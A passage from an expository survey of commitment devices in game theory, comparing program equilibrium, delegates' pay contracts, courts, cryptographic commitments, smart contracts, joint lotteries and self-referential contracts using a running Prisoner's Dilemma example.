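The same construction works for any finite game with any number of players. For *n* players, the text lists *n* agreed strategies and *n*(*n* − 1) punishments, one for each pair of a deviator and a punisher. Together, the punishers' strategies hold the deviator to the minmax payoff. With three players, if the third submits a different text, the first two programs each carry out their own part of the punishment. The program checks the players in order and punishes the first one whose text differs. Its response to several players deviating at once does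 not affect the result, because an equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player.

This implies Tennenholtz's second theorem, which states that the payoffs possible in program equilibrium are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. In the running example, neither player can receive less than 1 in equilibrium, because each can guarantee at least 1 by submitting a program that always defects.

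"Feasible" has a narrower meaning here than in the repeated game. Each program randomises independently, so the players cannot use a shared lottery to coordinate their moves, and in some games this rules out certain payoffs. In the running example, independent randomising can still produce every payoff pair in the quadrilateral. For instance, the corner at (4.33, 1), described earlier as a lottery between two outcomes, also arises if Ben always cooperates and Ann cooperates with probability one third. Real computers store probabilities only to a limited number of digits, so they would only approximate some of these payoffs.

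The theorem covers poor outcomes as well as good ones. A text under which both programs cooperate half the time gives each player 2.25, and it is an equilibrium just like the text that gives each player 3. Polo and Tedeschi's theorem for contracts also covers both kinds of outcome.

### Without a delegate's preferences

In the delegation game, the delegates still choose their moves after the principals sign the contracts. In the program game, the two submitted programs determine both moves, or their probabilities. Nobody makes a later decision, so the only equilibrium to look for is in the players' choice of programs.

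Using programs therefore avoids several of the difficulties with target contracts. Two exact-match programs always cooperate, without the delegates' indifference or a second equilibrium in which they defect against each other. Running a program also takes no effort that needs rewarding, so Merzoni's objection does not apply.

The trade-off over the bonus, which let Ben profit from occasional defection, also disappears. If he submits a program that defects 10 per cent of the time, its text differs from Ann's, so her program defects for certain and he averages 0.1 instead of 3. The exact-match program can be this strict because it responds to the instruction to randomise, whereas the contract pays according to the resulting move.

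Programs also save the delegate's wage, but running them reduces the players' payoffs. Fortnow models this by multiplying a player's payoff by a number δ, slightly below 1, for every step the player's program takes. If two exact-match programs each need *t* steps, their players get 3δ<sup>*t*</sup> each, while a player who deviates gets at most 1. Fortnow suggests that δ is about 1 − 10<sup>−12</sup> with 2008 technology. Cooperation would then remain worthwhile even if the comparison took a trillion steps, and comparing two short files takes far fewer.

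All of this assumes that the computer runs the submitted programs faithfully and that no player can replace their program after reading the other player's. A program, unlike a delegate, has no preferences of its own, but the players still depend on whoever operates the computer.

### Settling on one program

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If Ben's program defects whatever it reads, Ann gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so she can do no better than to submit a program that always defects. The same is true for Ben if Ann's program always defects. Duclaux and colleagues state the general result that any equilibrium of the original game in which the players do not randomise is still an equilibrium when each player submits a program that always plays their equilibrium move. Such a program ignores the other player's program, so anyone who deviates faces the same choice as in the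 original game.

Nakayama sets out the position in a table that adds the self-recognising program to the two original moves. With the payoffs of the running example it looks like this:

| Ann's payoff, Ben's payoff | Ben: always cooperate | Ben: always defect | Ben: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann: always defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann: exact match** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

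The table has two equilibria, one in which both players always defect and one in which both submit the exact-match program. A player choosing among these three programs has good reason to submit the exact-match program, because it does as well as constant defection against the first two and better against the third. Nakayama adds an evolutionary argument that a few exact-match programs could enter a population of defectors and do better than them, because they would do equally well against the defectors and better against each other. A few defectors could not do the same in a population of exact-match programs.

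Neither argument carries over fully to the program game, where players can submit any program. Ben might submit one that cooperates only with the text "always defect". Constant defection would then give Ann 5, and the exact-match program would give her 1. Ben has no obvious reason to do this, but the possibility means the exact-match program is not the safe choice against every program. The evolutionary argument does not show which version of the program will take over. Howard noted that adding a few spaces to a line produces a new program that recognises its own copies and defects against the original.

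Ann and Ben therefore have to agree on the same text in advance, because their programs can read each other's code only after the players have submitted it. LaVictoire and colleagues also object that cooperation between exact-match programs requires coordination beyond the exchange of source code. If Ann and Ben can talk beforehand and both want mutual cooperation, agreeing on a text need not be difficult. Ann can send Ben a file. If he expects her to submit it, whatever her intentions, he can expect to get 3 by submitting it too and at most 1 otherwise.

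Agreeing on a text is harder if they want different things. Suppose Ann proposes the text above, which gives her 4 and Ben 1.5, and Ben proposes one with the roles reversed. If they submit different texts, both programs defect.

| Ann's payoff, Ben's payoff | Ben submits Ann's text | Ben submits his own text |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann submits her own text** | 4, 1.5 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann submits Ben's text** | 1, 1 | 1.5, 4 |

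Ann and Ben would both rather agree on either text than fail to agree, but each prefers a different one. If Ann could submit her preferred text first and show Ben that she could no longer change it, his best reply would be to copy it. Copying would also be his best reply to any other text that gave him more than 1, so Ann could submit one that gave her almost 4.33.

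## What makes each commitment binding

Ann profits from submitting her text first only if she cannot change it afterwards, and the text alone does not stop her. A delegate's contract has the same weakness. Enforcement consists of three tasks: keeping the instructions fixed after the other side has read them, carrying them out, and turning the result into a real move or payment. A program makes the second task easier, but somebody still has to do the other two, so a program needs an outside enforcer just as a contract does.

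| Task | Pay contract | Submitted program | Smart contract on a blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fix the instructions** | A rule or register that exposes any change | The computer that stores the files | The network's validators |
| **Carry them out** | The delegate, for pay | The computer that runs the files | The network's validators |
| **Make the result real** | The delegate makes the move; a court and its officers secure the pay | Whoever controls the thing at stake | The ledger, for money already deposited in the contract |

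In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Ben's side is going to cooperate, Ann gains 2 from a failure at any of these points, whether she changes her instructions unnoticed, has somebody carry them out wrongly, or ignores the result.

Tennenholtz's theorems assume that something turns the programs' outputs into moves, but he notes that the computer that determines the strategies need not be the authority that executes them. In his disk-space example, one computer can do both, because a computer that controls the disks can open them as soon as the programs have finished. If the programs instead decide whether Ann and Ben will each ship some goods, and both output "cooperate", Ann still has to go to the warehouse. If nothing enforces that output, she is back in the original game against an opponent who is about to cooperate, and she gets 5 by staying at home.

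According to Kornhauser and MacLeod (2010), in *Contracts between Legal Persons*, a court that hears a contract dispute finds the facts, interprets the contract and chooses a remedy. If the loser does not pay, the winner has to return to court for an order that sends the sheriff to seize assets, so strictly speaking it is the sheriff who enforces the contract.

### What a court has to know

In one respect, the contracts in the running example are easy for a court to enforce. Ann owes her delegate *w* unless her delegate cooperates and Ben's defects. The court only has to order Ann to pay. It doesn't have to make anyone cooperate, and in the one-shot game an order to do so would come too late. This suits common-law courts, whose standard remedy is expectation damages, a sum that gives the injured party the value of what the other party promised. Kornhauser and MacLeod contrast this remedy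 with the usual assumption in economics that courts make people do exactly what they promised.

The court has to know whether the payment is due. Economists call an action *observable* if the players can see it and *verifiable* if they can also prove it to the court. Models usually assume that a court can establish verifiable actions without cost or error, and can't establish other actions at all. Kornhauser and MacLeod think that a court can establish most real actions, but only at some cost and with some risk of error.

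In the running game, a court could infer the moves from Ann's payoff alone, because each pair of moves gives her a different payoff (0, 1, 3 or 5). Ann would then have a reason to hide income, since she would avoid paying *w* if she persuaded the court that she got 0. Her delegate could sue, but in the United States each side normally pays its own legal costs. Hiring a delegate is worthwhile only if *w* is less than 2, the whole gain from cooperation, so the wage from a single game may be too small to justify a lawsuit.

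A court may also be able to verify only part of what happened. Watson (2024), in the supplement to *Contractual Chains*, gives an example with a manager and two workers. The manager earns 5 for each worker who works hard, and hard work costs a worker 3. The court can tell only whether *both* worked hard, so each contract has to pay the same in all other cases. A bonus of 4 each would cover the workers' costs and leave the manager 2. But the manager negotiates with each worker privately, and can decline to sign with one without the other finding out. The worker who signed works hard, the manager earns 5, and no bonus is due because the two did not both work hard. Watson proves that no equilibrium of this game has both workers working hard, whatever procedure the parties use to negotiate.

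Suppose a court could tell only whether Ann's and Ben's delegates had both cooperated. If Ben's delegate defected, Ann's delegate would earn the same whether she cooperated or defected. Her pay would then give her no reason to defect too, so Ann would depend on her delegate's goodwill for protection against exploitation.

Even a well-informed court may not enforce every threat. *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* (Celik and Peters, 2014) studies contracts that bind the players only if everyone agrees. If anyone refuses, the contracts are void and each player does what is best for itself, so a cartel cannot commit a member to cut its price to zero to punish a firm that stays out.

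How much this restriction matters depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it has no effect, because the punishment is defection, which each player would choose anyway. In Huck and colleagues' duopoly it matters a great deal. An owner bound to produce 60 units could push the price to zero and leave the other owner with no profit, so an owner facing that threat would accept almost any agreement. Without that threat, an owner who refuses to sign still earns 400, the profit when both owners run their own firms, so any agreement has to offer at least that much.

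### Secret renegotiation

A court normally acts only if a party to the contract complains. Ben is not a party to the contract between Ann and her delegate, so he normally can't complain if they agree to change it, and neither of them has a reason to.

Ann and her delegate have good reason to change their contract. Under the simple contract, the delegate earns *w* with either move against a cooperator, so Ann can get her to defect with a small side payment. If Ann pays 0.01 for a defection, she gets 5 instead of 3 and comes out 1.99 ahead, while the contract that Ben's side has read is unchanged. A bonus for mutual cooperation would not stop her, because she could compensate her delegate for losing it with the money she no longer owed. Whatever the terms of the public contract, Ann and her delegate jointly gain 2 by defecting against a cooperator. Ben and his delegate are in the same position.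 Once everyone expects side deals, both delegates defect and each principal is back to 1.

Merzoni regards observability as a stronger assumption than it sounds. Theorists usually take it to mean that principals and delegates can commit never to renegotiate, even when both would gain from it. Someone would have to hold them to a contract that neither still wants.

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, ask when a commitment can survive renegotiation. If the parties can renegotiate freely at any point, the delegate always ends up playing as the principal would, so the contract binds nobody. For the contract to bind, something must obstruct renegotiation, and the obstacle they study is that a principal may be unable to see what the opponent has done.

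In one bargaining example, a proposer offers the responder either 1 or 2, and a refusal leaves both sides with nothing. The responder's delegate collects the responder's share and must hand over 2 after accepting an offer, or 0.5 after refusing one. If the offer is 1, the delegate refuses, because accepting would lose 1 and refusing loses only 0.5. The delegate and the responder would both gain from a new deal in which the delegate accepts and hands over 0.8. But the responder has not seen the offer, and a delegate who had been offered 2 would propose the same deal. The responder can therefore reasonably reject any new deal that pays less than 2. The threat to refuse a low offer remains credible, so the proposer offers 2.

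This does not work in every game. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's other example, the delegate can offer the principal a payment that is better than the old contract whatever the opponent did, so the principal accepts without needing to know the opponent's move. It also looks unlikely to work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting gives Ann a higher payoff whatever Ben does.

Private information can also obstruct renegotiation. Gerratana and Koçkesen describe a model by Dewatripont (1988) in which a firm's public contract with its union can keep a competitor out of the market. The firm and the union may renegotiate after the competitor enters, but by then the firm has information relevant to its profits that the union lacks, which makes a new agreement harder to reach.

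### Renegotiation in the open

Merzoni's own solution lets the parties renegotiate, as long as everybody learns the final contracts before the delegates move. He studies a duopoly in which owners reward managers for a mixture of profit and sales. After the owners announce their contracts, a manager who now expects to earn less than he could elsewhere can threaten to quit, and both firms then write new contracts.

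In Huck and colleagues' market, for example, this can support collusion. Suppose each manager receives the firm's profit minus 15 for every unit sold, plus or minus a fixed sum that brings his pay to what he could earn elsewhere. The deduction leads each manager to produce only 15 units, and each firm earns 450, half the maximum joint profit. If the first owner dropped the deduction and the second owner's contract stayed the same, the first firm would produce 25 units and earn 625, while the second would produce 10 and earn 250.

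But the second manager's pay would fall by 125, to less than he could earn elsewhere. He threatens to quit, and both owners renegotiate. They end up with the sales bonuses described earlier, which lead to 24 units and a profit of 288 each. The first owner had hoped for 625 and would have earned 450 by keeping to the original contract.

Merzoni proves that contracts of this kind can support any symmetric outcome from the sales-bonus profit up to the joint maximum, and suggests that owners would naturally settle on the maximum. He assumes that both contracts are reopened together in a single round, as a simplification of a longer series of changes and counter-changes.

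It still requires that no side deal stays secret. Merzoni mentions some ways to ensure this, such as having shareholders ratify chief executives' contracts or depositing the contracts in public records. He adds that managers who move in the same social circles may find it easier to monitor one another. Ruling out secret deals is less demanding than preventing all changes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, too, Ann's contract can be changed any number of times without harm, as long as Ben's delegate reads the version in force when the delegates move.

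### When courts refuse

Merzoni's owners are colluding at their customers' expense, and a court may refuse to help them even if it knows all the facts. Article 101 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) prohibits agreements between undertakings, roughly businesses, that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. It expressly includes agreements that fix prices or limit production, and makes prohibited agreements "automatically void". Agreements that improve production or promote progress can be exempt if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and substantial competition remains. Two rival firms that simply agreed to produce 15 units each would be very unlikely to qualify.

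Under American federal law, courts similarly do not enforce illegal promises. In *Kaiser Steel Corp. v. Mullins* (1982), a company had promised to pay into union funds according to how much coal it bought from producers who did not contribute to them. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore held that the company could argue in its defence that the promise was illegal under antitrust or labour law.

The rule does not cancel every contract connected with a cartel. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), a buyer refused to pay for goods because the sale was linked to an agreement that restricted deliveries. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that this kind of defence had found little favour and let the seller recover the price. But the Court accepted in its judgment, reproduced on FindLaw, that no court could enforce the agreement to restrict deliveries.

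It is less clear how these rules apply to delegates' pay. Each contract is between an owner and that owner's manager, so the two rivals need not sign anything together. Merzoni also points out that his collusive contracts make pay rise with profit, as ordinary ones do, so antitrust authorities would have trouble recognising them. He concludes that the authorities should examine delegation as well. None of this is an obstacle when cooperation harms nobody outside the game, as with Hume's two farmers.

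A court's refusal to enforce an arrangement has less effect when a program carries it out, because the program can still run after the arrangement is declared void. The law still applies to firms that collude through software, since Article 101 prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements.

### The machine that runs the programs

A program's commitment can fail if its owner secretly changes the file after the other program has read it. Suppose Ann and Ben both submit the exact-match program. Ben's program reads Ann's file, finds that the texts are the same and outputs "cooperate". If Ann can then replace her file with one that always defects, before the computer runs it, she gets 5 instead of 3. She would gain the same 2 from a secret side deal with a delegate, but she would have to pay the delegate. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists changes made after inspection among the problems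 that program equilibrium faces in practice. Tennenholtz's model rules them out by assuming that the computer runs the same files that the programs read.

A cryptographic *commitment scheme* can help to fix a text. Ann combines her text with a random number to compute a short code, which she publishes. Later she reveals the text and the number, and Ben checks that they produce the same code. The scheme is *binding* if Ann cannot find a different text that fits the code, which prevents her from swapping her program. It is *hiding* if Ben cannot work out her text from the code alone, which lets both players choose their texts before either has read the other's. No scheme is both perfectly binding and perfectly hiding, as *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) notes, but some are perfectly binding and also hide the text from anyone with limited computing power.

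Locking in the texts can harm the players if they do it before they have coordinated. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a disputed resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand and find out too late that the two are incompatible. Ann and Ben run the same risk with the two texts from the end of the previous section, one of which gives Ann 4 and the other Ben 4. If each locks in the text they prefer, each gets only 1. They would have done better with a commitment that either could still withdraw.

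A fixed text also doesn't guarantee that the computer runs it. Whoever operates the machine could show Ann's program a false copy of Ben's file, run a different program or misreport the output. If Ben owns the machine, he can gain 2 by doing any of these. The players therefore need a neutral host, much as parties to a contract need a neutral judge, but a host may not be neutral. *Conditional Recall* cites work by Akbarpour and Li on auctioneers who can profit from the information bidders give them. This makes many standard auction designs unworkable without further commitments.

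A program still has one advantage over a delegate here. Because it has no preferences, nobody can tempt it with a better offer.

### Smart contracts

A blockchain is a shared ledger that spreads the host's work over many computers. The operators who keep it up to date are often called *validators*. A *smart contract* is a program stored on the ledger that can hold money and pay it out. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, describe smart contracts as a way to commit in a one-shot game, because nobody can change a contract once a player has deployed it. The commitment is then as strong as the network's cryptographic security.

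*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a smart contract as a cut in the game tree. A player who deploys a contract removes some of their own later moves, and everyone can see which. If only one player can do this, the result is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which a leader commits and the others respond as well as they can. This helps Ann no more than giving a delegate a fixed order would.

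When both players deploy contracts, the options that the leader's contract removes can depend on the follower's contract. Ann deploys a contract that removes her option to defect if Ben's contract removes his, and otherwise removes her option to cooperate. Ben gets 3 if he gives up defection and at most 1 if he does not, so both cooperate. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, a 2023 paper, points out that such a contract can check whether the other player has deployed one particular text, without analyzing the other player's code. It is then very close to the exact-match program, but runs on a blockchain.

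Firm commitments do not necessarily benefit everyone. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) describes a market with several vendors and one buyer in which a single vendor uses a contract to capture the whole gain of 1, leaving everyone else with 0. Players may also be unable to work out what they are committing to. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method for finding the equilibrium when there are two contracts and players see all earlier moves, but prove that the problem is computationally intractable in general when the number of contracts is unlimited.

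Smart contracts work best when the move itself is a payment. Gudmundsson and Hougaard sketch a system for joint investments in which each player deposits money and submits a rule for how much to invest given each choice the others might make. A coordinating contract finds a set of investments that fits all the rules, pays them out and returns the rest. Because the money is already deposited, nobody has to enforce collection, and a player's later insolvency does not matter.

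The coordinating contract may have to choose between several consistent outcomes. For example, if Ann and Ben each promise to match the other's move, they could both cooperate or both defect. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a set of rules by the consistent outcome they like best, which for both Ann and Ben is mutual cooperation. The matching rule is also safe, since even mutual defection gives each player as much as they could have guaranteed themselves without the rule.

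Smart contracts still depend on enforcers, who have their own interests. Blockchains commonly penalise validators who sign conflicting versions of the ledger, but *Too Late to Slash* (2026) describes how self-interested validators could coordinate such an attack without risking the penalty. *Price of Censorship* (2026) treats those who propose new entries as rational players who choose which transactions to include. If Ann and Ben's contract never reaches the ledger, it does not bind them. A gain of 2 in a single game is unlikely to justify corrupting a large network, but the same validators uphold many contracts at once, and the total at stake may be worth an attack.

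A blockchain also has no direct record of events outside it. Suppose Ann and Ben each deposit 2.5 with a smart contract, which a player loses by defecting. Like any bond worth more than 2, the deposits would make both cooperate. But if cooperating means shipping goods, somebody has to report to the contract whether Ann shipped hers. If the report is false, she could lose her deposit after cooperating or keep it after defecting. The validators can confirm that somebody submitted the report, but not that it is true, so verifiability is as much of a problem here as it is in court.

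### Commitments that others can check afterwards

A court usually examines a commitment only after the game has been played. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study what players can achieve with *ex post verifiable* commitments, where anyone who observes how the game was played can tell whether the players kept their word. A court or the loss of reputation can then penalize those who did not. Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider such verifiability close to necessary for any outside enforcement.

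Sauerberg and Oesterheld use such commitments to build *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to a game that make every player better off whatever they would otherwise have done, given mild assumptions about how people play similar games. The players might promise not to use certain moves, which the paper calls disarmament. They might let the outcome of a harmless substitute game decide what they do in the real one. Or, if they can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they might promise to act on that information.

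A dispute between two countries over a sea passage illustrates the substitute game. Each can press its claim by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If only one sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, each gets 2, and if both send their navies, they fight a costly war. Instead of acting, the countries write "navy" or "announcement" on slips of paper, reveal them and carry out an agreed plan for each combination. If only one writes "navy", the plan gives that country 5 and the other 2 on average. If both write "announcement", each averages 3.2, and if both write "navy", the plan is less destructive than the war. If the countries write down what they would otherwise have done, both can accept the arrangement without agreeing on who would have won.

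Sauerberg and Oesterheld contrast this with earlier schemes in which players give their representatives new goals. To trust such a scheme, the other side has to see how the representative makes decisions, which seems impossible when people make them in their heads. A public pay contract avoids part of this problem because a court can check what the delegate did and what she is owed, but Ben's side cannot tell from the contract whether anyone has promised her something else.

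In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann and Ben could use something simpler than slips of paper. They could sign an ordinary agreement to cooperate, if the law allows it and a court can verify their moves. Suppose the payoffs are sums of money. If Ben alone breaks the agreement, he gets 5 but owes Ann the 3 that she lost, which leaves him with 2 instead of the 3 he would have had by cooperating. If he might not have to pay, the agreement deters him only when the chance that he will is more than two thirds.

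Such penalties can also come from outside the courts. Kornhauser and MacLeod cite Macaulay (1963), who found that many firms keep to vague or informal agreements because they expect to do business again. Ann and Ben will not meet again, but a delegate who breaks a contract may lose other clients. Avery Katz (2008), in *Contractual Enforcement Institutions and the Structure of Information*, argues that penalties of this kind can replace legal enforcement in some cases and strengthen it in others.

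Others can also check programs afterwards if the host keeps both files, by running them again and comparing the results with the players' moves. This exposes a swapped file or an ignored output, but Ann gets back the 3 she lost only if Ben also has to compensate her. The check works less well for programs that randomise. If Ann's program cooperates half the time and she defects, that single defection does not show that she ignored the program. The players would have to draw their random numbers from a public source that neither controls, so that others can repeat the draw.

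## What each commitment can depend on

Ann and Ben can make their commitments depend on more than a public coin toss, and how much they can achieve depends on what else they can use. Ann might pay her delegate according to the delegate's own move, the outcome of both moves, or the contract that Ben has signed. If she appoints a program instead, its move can depend on the text of Ben's program, and might also depend on a prediction of what Ben's program will do (discussed in a later section).

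Paying for the delegate's own move does not help Ann in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it has the same effect as a fixed order.

Target contracts depend on the outcome, and they respond to a change in Ben's contract only through the delegate's choice. Ann's delegate has to read Ben's new contract, predict what Ben's delegate will do under it, and find that defecting gives a higher payoff. The exact-match program compares two texts and outputs a move, so it doesn't need to make this prediction.

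This difference explains why Ben could exploit the bonus for mutual cooperation. If Ann's contract could depend on the terms Ben has signed, she could withdraw the bonus as soon as he changed them.

### Pay that depends on the other contract

Most models of public delegation contracts do not let one contract depend on another. Katz calls this restriction ad hoc and drops it to obtain his folk theorem for hidden action. He also gives an example in which interdependent contracts support strictly more outcomes than independent ones.

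In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann could offer her delegate these terms:

```
IF the other delegate holds this same contract
THEN I pay w for cooperating and nothing for defecting
ELSE I pay w for defecting and nothing for cooperating
```

If Ben signs the same contract, each delegate earns *w* by cooperating and nothing by defecting, whatever the other delegate does. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominant for both, so mutual cooperation is their only equilibrium. Under target contracts, the delegates were indifferent and could also settle on mutual defection.

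If Ben signs anything else, or plays in person, Ann's delegate earns *w* only by defecting, and Ben gets at most 1. The scheme he used against the bonus paid his delegate only when the two moves differed. If he uses it here, Ann's delegate is certain to defect, so his delegate cooperates to earn the money, and Ben gets 0.

Hidden action also causes less trouble. Suppose the court cannot see a delegate's move and relies on a report that is right nine times out of ten. If both sides hold the contract, a delegate expects 0.9*w* from cooperating and 0.1*w* from defecting, so she cooperates as long as the extra effort costs her less than 0.8*w*. Ann can raise *w* to cover more effort and recover the cost through a fixed fee. With a target contract, a larger reward for cooperating would have given Ben more room to exploit it, but here he loses the benefit of the reward if he signs a different contract.

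The contract has the same form as the exact-match program, with payments in place of moves. Like that program, it doesn't rule out mutual defection, which is still an equilibrium if both principals sign contracts that reward only defection. Because the contract works through a delegate, a secret side deal defeats it, as it does a target contract.

*Contractual Chains* (Watson, 2024) keeps the restriction that Katz drops. In Watson's model, a contract may depend on what anybody does, but not on a contract between other people. One reason he gives is that a court enforcing one contract may not observe the others. The delegation game makes the contracts public, but Ann's delegate would still need to prove in court what Ben's contract said. A public register could provide that proof.

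Watson also shows that people can reach an efficient outcome without contracts that depend on other contracts. A series of two-party contracts can be enough if everyone's actions are verifiable, the contracts link all the players, and the parties can revise them over several rounds. Ann and Ben each have a contract only with their own delegate, so the two pairs are not linked and the theorem does not apply. Something would have to link them, such as an agency that has a contract with each delegate.

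### Devices that respond to devices

Kalai and colleagues offer a model that covers both contracts and programs. Each player chooses a *device* from a given set, and a response function *R* assigns a pair of moves to every pair of devices. If *D*₁ is Ann's set of devices, *D*₂ is Ben's and *S* is the set of move pairs in the original game, then

*R*: *D*₁ × *D*₂ → *S*.

Choosing devices is therefore an ordinary game, in which the payoffs for each pair of devices are those of the moves it leads to. An exact-match program is a device. So is the interdependent contract, if the other side's contract also determines what its delegate will do. A pair of target contracts fits only once somebody adds a rule about which equilibrium the delegates play, because the contracts leave two equilibria and *R* must have a single value. Duclaux and colleagues apply the idea more widely, counting company bylaws,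 constitutions and the weights of an AI model as possible commitment devices.

The flexible divorce lawyers, who cooperate only with each other, are also devices. To keep commitment voluntary, each player must be able to play the original game without a device, and the other side's device must not be able to tell which move such a player is about to make. A flexible lawyer therefore has to treat all unrepresented spouses alike, and attacks even those who have come to cooperate. A program, however, can treat the programs "always cooperate" and "always defect" differently, because their texts differ.

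Kalai and colleagues use two shops to show why a device should respond to the other device rather than to the move it produces. Each shop advertises a product for $500 and promises to undercut any competitor's price by $50. If "price" means what the competitor finally charges, each shop must charge $50 less than the other, which is impossible. If it means the price printed in the competitor's advertisement, each shop charges $450. This reading avoids circularity because both advertisements are fixed before either shop works out its final price.

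A shop's promise to match a rival's price, rather than beat it, can keep prices high. Suppose two shops sell a product that costs nothing to supply, and 100 buyers would each pay up to $500 for it. Buyers go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both shops charge $500, each takes $25,000. If one shop cut its price to $490 and the other did not react, the cheaper shop would attract every buyer and take $49,000. But if the other shop has promised to match any posted price, both end up charging $490, and the shop that cut its price first takes only $24,500.

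There is evidence that matching promises have this effect. *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* (Szentes, 2015) cites a 1991 study by Hess and Gerstner of two supermarket chains in North Carolina. After one chain, Winn Dixie, adopted a matching promise, the chains coordinated their prices and consumers were worse off. Later studies of other retailers also found that matching promises typically weaken competition, but most studies of promises to *beat* a competitor's price did not find this.

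Some people regard this as mixed evidence on whether the law should ban price promises. Szentes, however, would prohibit contracts that depend on other contracts because they make collusion possible, though not inevitable. Such contracts can help Ann and Ben in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they can hurt customers when sellers use them. In Szentes's model, when each customer can deal with only one seller, these contracts let the sellers collude and earn what a monopolist would, whereas ordinary contracts would lead to an efficient outcome.

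### Joint lotteries

Some agreements require more than a response to the other device. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which each player can fight or relinquish:

| Ann's payoff, Ben's payoff | Ben fights | Ben relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Ann relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is strictly dominant and guarantees each player at least 2. No single pair of moves gives both players more than 2, but they could average 5 each by tossing a coin to decide who fights and who relinquishes. They could take turns if they met repeatedly, but they play only once.

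Separate coins do not work nearly as well. If each player independently fights with probability *p*, each averages *p*(10 − 8*p*), which reaches a maximum of 3.125 when *p* is 5/8. The average is low because both players fight 39 per cent of the time and both relinquish 14 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues report the same limit of 3.125 for Tennenholtz's programs in a variant of this game. His programs randomise independently, which was enough in the running Prisoner's Dilemma but not here.

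To reach (5, 5), the two devices need a shared lottery that neither player can rig. Kalai and colleagues use a *jointly controlled lottery*. Each player submits a description of the agreed lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move, which in this game is to fight. If the descriptions match, the devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the result is below 0.5, Ann fights and Ben relinquishes. Otherwise, Ben fights and Ann relinquishes. If the descriptions differ, both devices make their fallback moves.

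Suppose Ben picks his number at random, with every value equally likely, and Ann tries to win by always submitting 0.3. The result is below 0.5 if Ben's number is below 0.2 or at least 0.7, which happens with probability one half. Any other number gives Ann the same chance, so she may as well pick hers at random too. If she describes a different lottery, Ben's device fights and she gets at most 2 instead of 5.

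The method fails if Ann sees Ben's number before she chooses her own. Kalai and colleagues discuss a similar contract for allocating something indivisible, such as custody of a child. Each parent submits the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope, and the outcome depends on whether the numbers match. The parents could also do this in the open by each publishing a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can feasibly tell which, but the parent who chose the number can prove it later by revealing the factors.

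Programs could also run a joint lottery. Ann and Ben could each write a randomly chosen number into their program. The programs would check that the rest of the two texts was the same, then add the numbers. Tennenholtz's result excludes such lotteries because it considers only equilibria in which each player submits one definite program. Duclaux and colleagues call an equilibrium in which players may randomise over programs a *mixed program equilibrium*. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies a more direct solution, in which every program receives the same sequence of random numbers. Pay contracts could similarly depend on a public random draw, as Watson's model allows.

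### Contracts that refer to each other

The phrase "this same contract" in Ann's terms refers to the contract that contains it, so it may not have a clear meaning. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) shows how to write such a contract without assuming that it does. An earlier version with the same title (Peters and Szentes, 2009) works through the method for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

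In one of their examples, Pennsylvania gives a tax exemption to people who work there but live in another state, as long as their home state has a reciprocal agreement. The other state's law cannot exempt Pennsylvanians unconditionally, because Pennsylvania would then have no reason to exempt that state's residents in return. The law has to exempt only the residents of states with reciprocal laws. But a law is reciprocal if it exempts the residents of states with reciprocal laws, so the definition is circular.

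Price-matching advertisements have a related problem. If Ben posts a high price and makes no promise, Ann should drop her own promise and undercut him. Ben needs a promise like hers to prevent this. Each advertisement therefore has to depend on both the other's posted price and the other's promise.

Peters and Szentes start with a formal language that can express ordinary arithmetic and allow every contract that the language can define. They reject the alternative of adding a special "reciprocal contract" and declaring that two of them lead to cooperation, because that would build the desired result into the model. Each finite text in the language has its own number, called its *Gödel code*. In the simplest case, a contract is a rule that turns the other contract's code into a move.

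Ann might want to write "cooperate if the other contract's code is *n*, and otherwise defect", where *n* is this contract's own code. In general, no value of *n* works, because putting a number into the text changes the text and therefore its code.

The solution is to write a template that leaves one number, *x*, open:

```
Take the text whose code is x.
Set the open number in that text to x.
Work out the code of the resulting contract.
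IF the other contract has that code
THEN cooperate
ELSE defect
```

The template is not yet a contract, because *x* has no value. But it is a text, so it has a code, say 57. Setting *x* to 57 turns the template into a contract with a different code, say 912.

A judge can now apply the contract one line at a time. The text with code 57 is the template. Setting its open number to 57 produces the contract the judge is applying. That contract has code 912, so Ann must cooperate if Ben's contract also has code 912 and defect otherwise. The contract refers to its own code without containing the number 912. Howard's BASIC program used a similar trick.

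Since every other text has a different code, the contract supports cooperation in the same way as the exact-match program.

Ann's and Ben's contracts may need to differ, for instance to name different people or prescribe different moves. Peters and Szentes then use one template per player, each with an open number for every player. Replacing the open numbers with the templates' codes produces contracts that refer to one another. A judge can work out from Ann's contract exactly what text Ben's should contain, and vice versa. Pay contracts could use the same method, with the delegate's pay in place of the move.

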